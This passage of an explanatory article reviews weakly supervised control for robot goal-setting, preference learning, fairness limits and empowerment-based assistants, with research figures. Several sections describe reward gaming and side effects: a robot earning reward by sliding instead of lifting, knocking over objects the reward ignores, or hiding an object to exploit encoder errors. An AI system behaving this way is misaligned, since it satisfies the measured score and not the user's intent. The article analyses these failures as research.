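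The maze experiment makes it more likely that WSC learns faster because of how it selects practice goals, and less likely that the two-number goal description is responsible. But the comparison is limited because even the random codes in the mazes identified each goal location, whereas SkewFit's VAE barely captured the target object in a crowded scene. A policy still needs a goal description that specifies the right object and where it should go, even if the description may not need to give accurate distances.

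## Does it let people steer an agent towards the goals they mean?

Lee and colleagues write in the paper's Broader Impact statement that weak supervision "may be an inexpensive yet effective step towards human-AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They reason that people can tell an agent which differences between situations to ignore, as well as which outcomes they like.

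### Preferences and factors

Researchers had already trained agents from comparisons, but those comparisons were preferences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, set out the usual method for pairs of images. It assumes that a person prefers image i to image j with probability

exp(r(s_i)) / [exp(r(s_i)) + exp(r(s_j))],

where r is a reward function. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the person's answers. If r scores one image a point higher than another, for example, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers it.

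This produces a single ranking from worse to better. If a person always prefers the door to be open wider, r rises with the door angle and the robot learns to open the door fully. Someone who wants the door half open has to answer a new set of questions. WSC instead uses comparisons to create a scale, and a user can later pick any point on it.

The drawback of WSC is that it does not learn which goals are good. An encoder that measures door angles has no information about whether opening the door would hit someone behind it. The user has to consider such risks when choosing the goal.

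The two kinds of comparison can also overlap. If people rank images by tidiness or safety, their rankings already involve a value judgement. If tidiness were the only relevant factor and the goal were always to maximise it, WSC would amount to a form of preference learning.

### Fairness

Lee and colleagues suggest fairness as one use for an agent that disregards certain factors. A designer who wants an agent to treat people of different ages or races equally could make its encoding of what it observes invariant to protected attributes such as race or gender, instead of writing this goal into the reward function. The researchers call this form of invariance "important yet delicate", but did not test it.

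The theory behind the encoder supports a limited version of the idea. Under ideal conditions, two scenes that differ only in a person's race have the same values for the relevant factors, so the robot gets the same reward in both. But this does not guarantee equal treatment, because the relevant factors may differ between groups. For example, if a robot earns reward for each parcel it delivers, and people of one race mostly live in buildings without lifts, the robot can earn more by serving other buildings first, although race never enters the reward. Noticing and correcting this pattern would require the information about race that the designer removed.

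WSC also restricts only the goals and rewards. The policy's input still comes from an ordinary VAE, which may encode a person's age or skin colour, so the policy's behaviour can depend on those attributes. Sometimes it should, because a robot that hands objects to everyone at the same speed may be too fast for some older people.

### Setting a goal directly

WSC lets the user specify a goal with latent values whose meanings are known. In the tests with a grid of latent goals, each value largely controlled one coordinate of the blue object's final position. A user could therefore choose a target without first producing a picture of it. The latent values are not in centimetres, so the user would have to calibrate them by encoding a few images with known positions.

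A user can tell from the two goal numbers what the robot is aiming for, but not what route the arm will take or what it will hit on the way. The policy is still a neural network, and the goal numbers do not explain how it works.

### Naming the right factors

If a user names the wrong factors, the robot can accurately pursue the wrong goal. Lee and colleagues expect that the agent may take longer to learn some tasks if the user overlooks a factor. They consider it worse to add a spurious factor, because the agent may then be "blinded" to parts of the world. They leave the automatic detection of spurious labels to future work.

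The paper does not explain how a spurious factor would blind the agent. The reward formula suggests that leaving out a factor can be just as serious, because the reward depends only on the factors in I. If the user leaves out the height of an object the robot should lift, the robot can earn full reward by sliding it along the table to the right spot. Adding lighting to I would instead bring back the problem of goals the robot cannot control.

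The researchers expect naming factors to need less expertise. That is plausible for door angles, but harder to judge for a task like tidying a kitchen, where even an expert might not think of every relevant property in advance.

Later work has used vision-language models (VLMs), which accept both images and text, for part of this job. In *CDE* (2025), Mao, Liu and colleagues gave a VLM a written task description and had it identify the relevant objects in the scene. The policy learned to reconstruct this information, and the accuracy of its reconstructions served as an extra reward to guide exploration. The method worked despite noisy VLM output and achieved 80% success on a task with a real Franka arm. But the user still has to describe the task, and may omit the same things they would have left out of I.

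### What the reward leaves out

Even a correct list of factors can leave out things the user cares about. Suppose the robot moves the blue object to its target and knocks the red one off the table. WSC gives this outcome the same score as if the red object had stayed put. If the red object is in the way, the robot may even learn to hit it, since the reward doesn't penalise doing so.

The experiments could not reveal this problem because the test score in the pushing tasks also depended only on the blue object's distance from its target. A policy that scattered the other objects could have received a perfect score.

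To prevent side effects on the red object, the user could add its two coordinates to I and set their target to its current position. But this would make the method less efficient. With ten distinguishable levels per coordinate, the number of goal combinations would rise from 100 to 10,000. The robot would also spend part of its practice pushing the red object to random places, which is the kind of practice WSC was meant to avoid.

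Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, let the user choose the relevant variables after training. Their policy receives a reference state g and a query q, which is a list of ones and zeros marking the variables that count. The distance to the goal is

d_q(s, g) = (1/n) Σ q_i (s_i − g_i)²,

where n is the number of ones in q. The robot succeeds when this distance falls below a set tolerance. During training, the method pairs states from recorded attempts with many different queries. A state in which the gripper holds a cube can then serve as an example of reaching a goal for the cube, the gripper or both.

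The researchers tested this on OGBench, a set of tasks with recorded data that Eysenbach helped create. The average success rate across five learning algorithms and five object-handling tasks rose from 24.5% when the robot had to match the entire state to 55.0% with queries. Training only on the variables that define each task gave 60.6%, but the resulting policy cannot switch to other variables later. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, however, one algorithm's success rate fell from 82% to 54%.

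With this method, a user who sees the red object fall could add its position to the query without retraining the robot, provided the recorded data covered such goals. The user would still have to notice the problem. The experiments used exact state variables instead of camera images. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that a version for images could replace those variables with latent factors, and WSC's encoder produces factors of this kind.

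### When the encoder is wrong

The robot's reward depends on the encoder's estimate of the blue object's position, which can be wrong. Training can make this worse by reinforcing behaviour that earns reward through the encoder's errors. For example, if the encoder gives a value close to the goal when the arm hides the object, the robot could learn to cover the object instead of moving it.

Lee and colleagues report no such case. Their tests would probably have exposed one, because they measured the object's true position in the simulator. A user whose robot has only a camera couldn't check this way.

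To fix this, the researchers suggest collecting labels during practice, but someone would then have to keep answering questions while the robot trains. Vision-language models (VLMs) can now do some of this labelling. Chen and colleagues repeatedly showed a VLM a written goal and two images from the agent's experience, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They used the answers to update the reward as practice continued.

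They checked the VLMs' answers on 100 questions per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 70–91% of them, depending on the task, and on 84% for opening a drawer. Two smaller models scored 50% on the drawer questions, no better than guessing. Agents trained with the full method still succeeded in every test episode on all six control and object-handling tasks, as did agents trained with an earlier VLM-based method. The new method did better in the video game Minecraft, where its agents milked a cow 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier method. These averages come from only three training runs with five test episodes each.

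WSC might tolerate such errors less well. Its encoders got noticeably worse when 10% of the labels were wrong, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 16% of the drawer questions wrong. But that model is from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Chen and colleagues also asked about progress towards one goal, so the answers are preferences for a single task. They did not test whether a VLM could answer WSC's questions about separate factors.

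Hidden objects are still difficult for VLMs too. The experiments in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) made the simulated robot transparent during training so that its arm would not block the VLM's view, but a physical robot cannot be made transparent.

Updating the reward during practice can make it inconsistent. Chen and colleagues scored the same expert demonstration with their reward model after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps, and the scores changed substantially. They therefore added a second model that compares the current image with an earlier one and rewards progress. WSC avoids such shifts because its encoder stays fixed.

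### Eysenbach's later work on specifying goals

Much of Eysenbach's later work also aims to make it easier to tell an agent what to do. Schwarz (2024), in *Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty*, describes algorithms that take one image of the desired outcome from the user, such as a table set for dinner. This is simple for the user, but the image also shows the position of every chair and the light from the window. The agent has to work out which details to match unless it has something like WSC's list of relevant factors.

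A written instruction can leave such details out. As a doctoral student, Eysenbach said in a podcast interview with the AI company Imbue that specifying tasks with language instead of images was an exciting direction. The idea was to combine methods that link images to text with methods that link an agent's actions to future states.

Another project reduced what the user has to provide during training. Schwarz (2025), in *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*, reports on work by Grace Liu, Michael Tang and Eysenbach in which simulated robots received a single difficult goal and no feedback on their progress. They learned faster than robots that received feedback. One robot dropped a block and then hit it into the box, as if playing table tennis. The solution was inventive, but it shows that a goal can leave open how the robot should reach it, and someone who wants a fragile object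 put in a box probably doesn't want the robot to hit it there.

In July 2025, Eysenbach won a five-year award of nearly $600,000 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to study how agents can discover reusable skills by themselves. The plan NSF published includes using these skills to develop new ways for people to interact with reinforcement-learning systems. Eysenbach says on a personal home page that methods needing no labels or human supervision are a special interest, whereas WSC depends on human labels to decide what the robot practises.

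### Helping without being told the goal

Eysenbach has also worked on assistants that do not need to know a person's goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a paper that Eysenbach co-wrote, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is the influence of the person's actions on what happens later. They measure it by the mutual information

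I(a; s⁺ | s),

where s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a future state. The assistant maximises the sum of this quantity over time, giving less weight to later steps.

Suppose a person in a corridor is equally likely to try any of four doors. If all four are locked, the choice makes no difference and the mutual information is zero. An assistant can help without knowing which room the person wants by unlocking all the doors. If each door leads to a different room, the choice then determines where the person ends up, and the mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

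To estimate this influence, the method learns to predict future states with and without knowledge of the person's action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. Myers and colleagues proved that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises a lower bound on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, so it does not guarantee help with any particular goal.

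The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the empowering assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's reward. The researchers did not test the method with real people.

With WSC, people state in advance what matters, and then the robot does the task. An empowering assistant needs no such list and leaves the choice of goal to the person. It may therefore avoid some harm that nobody thought to mention. For example, if knocking the red object off the table limits what the person can do next, the assistant's reward can fall even though no one listed that object as relevant.

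But people sometimes want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only tried to preserve options could work against that decision. People also couldn't ask it for a particular outcome, such as a door open at 30 degrees.

They also warn that designers must decide whom to empower. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem in simulated grid worlds where an assistant could move boxes to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence under the trained assistant than under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random, in 27–96% of the generated worlds. WSC has a similar gap, since its reward includes other people's interests only if the user names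 them as factors.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers, Jens Tuyls, Sergey Levine, Anca Dragan and Eysenbach applied the idea to language models that suggest code. The researchers reasoned that a programmer who types predictable code has little influence on the outcome, so the assistant should write that code and stop when a real choice comes up.

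The method cuts off existing code at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It selects the longest continuation whose probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a chosen threshold, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop. This needs no human ratings, but it is only a rough substitute for measuring empowerment, because it treats predictable text as giving the programmer little control.

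In a study, 14 of 18 programmers (78%) preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or word pieces. The p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The programmers accepted 8.1% of this assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted.

The assistant's suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, averaging 44 characters instead of 82. Some participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method solved more problems than assistants limited to 10 tokens, so brevity alone does not explain its performance there, but the human study did not include that comparison. Its participants worked on set problems with test cases, so it did not test how well the assistant helps people whose goals are unclear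 or change as they work.
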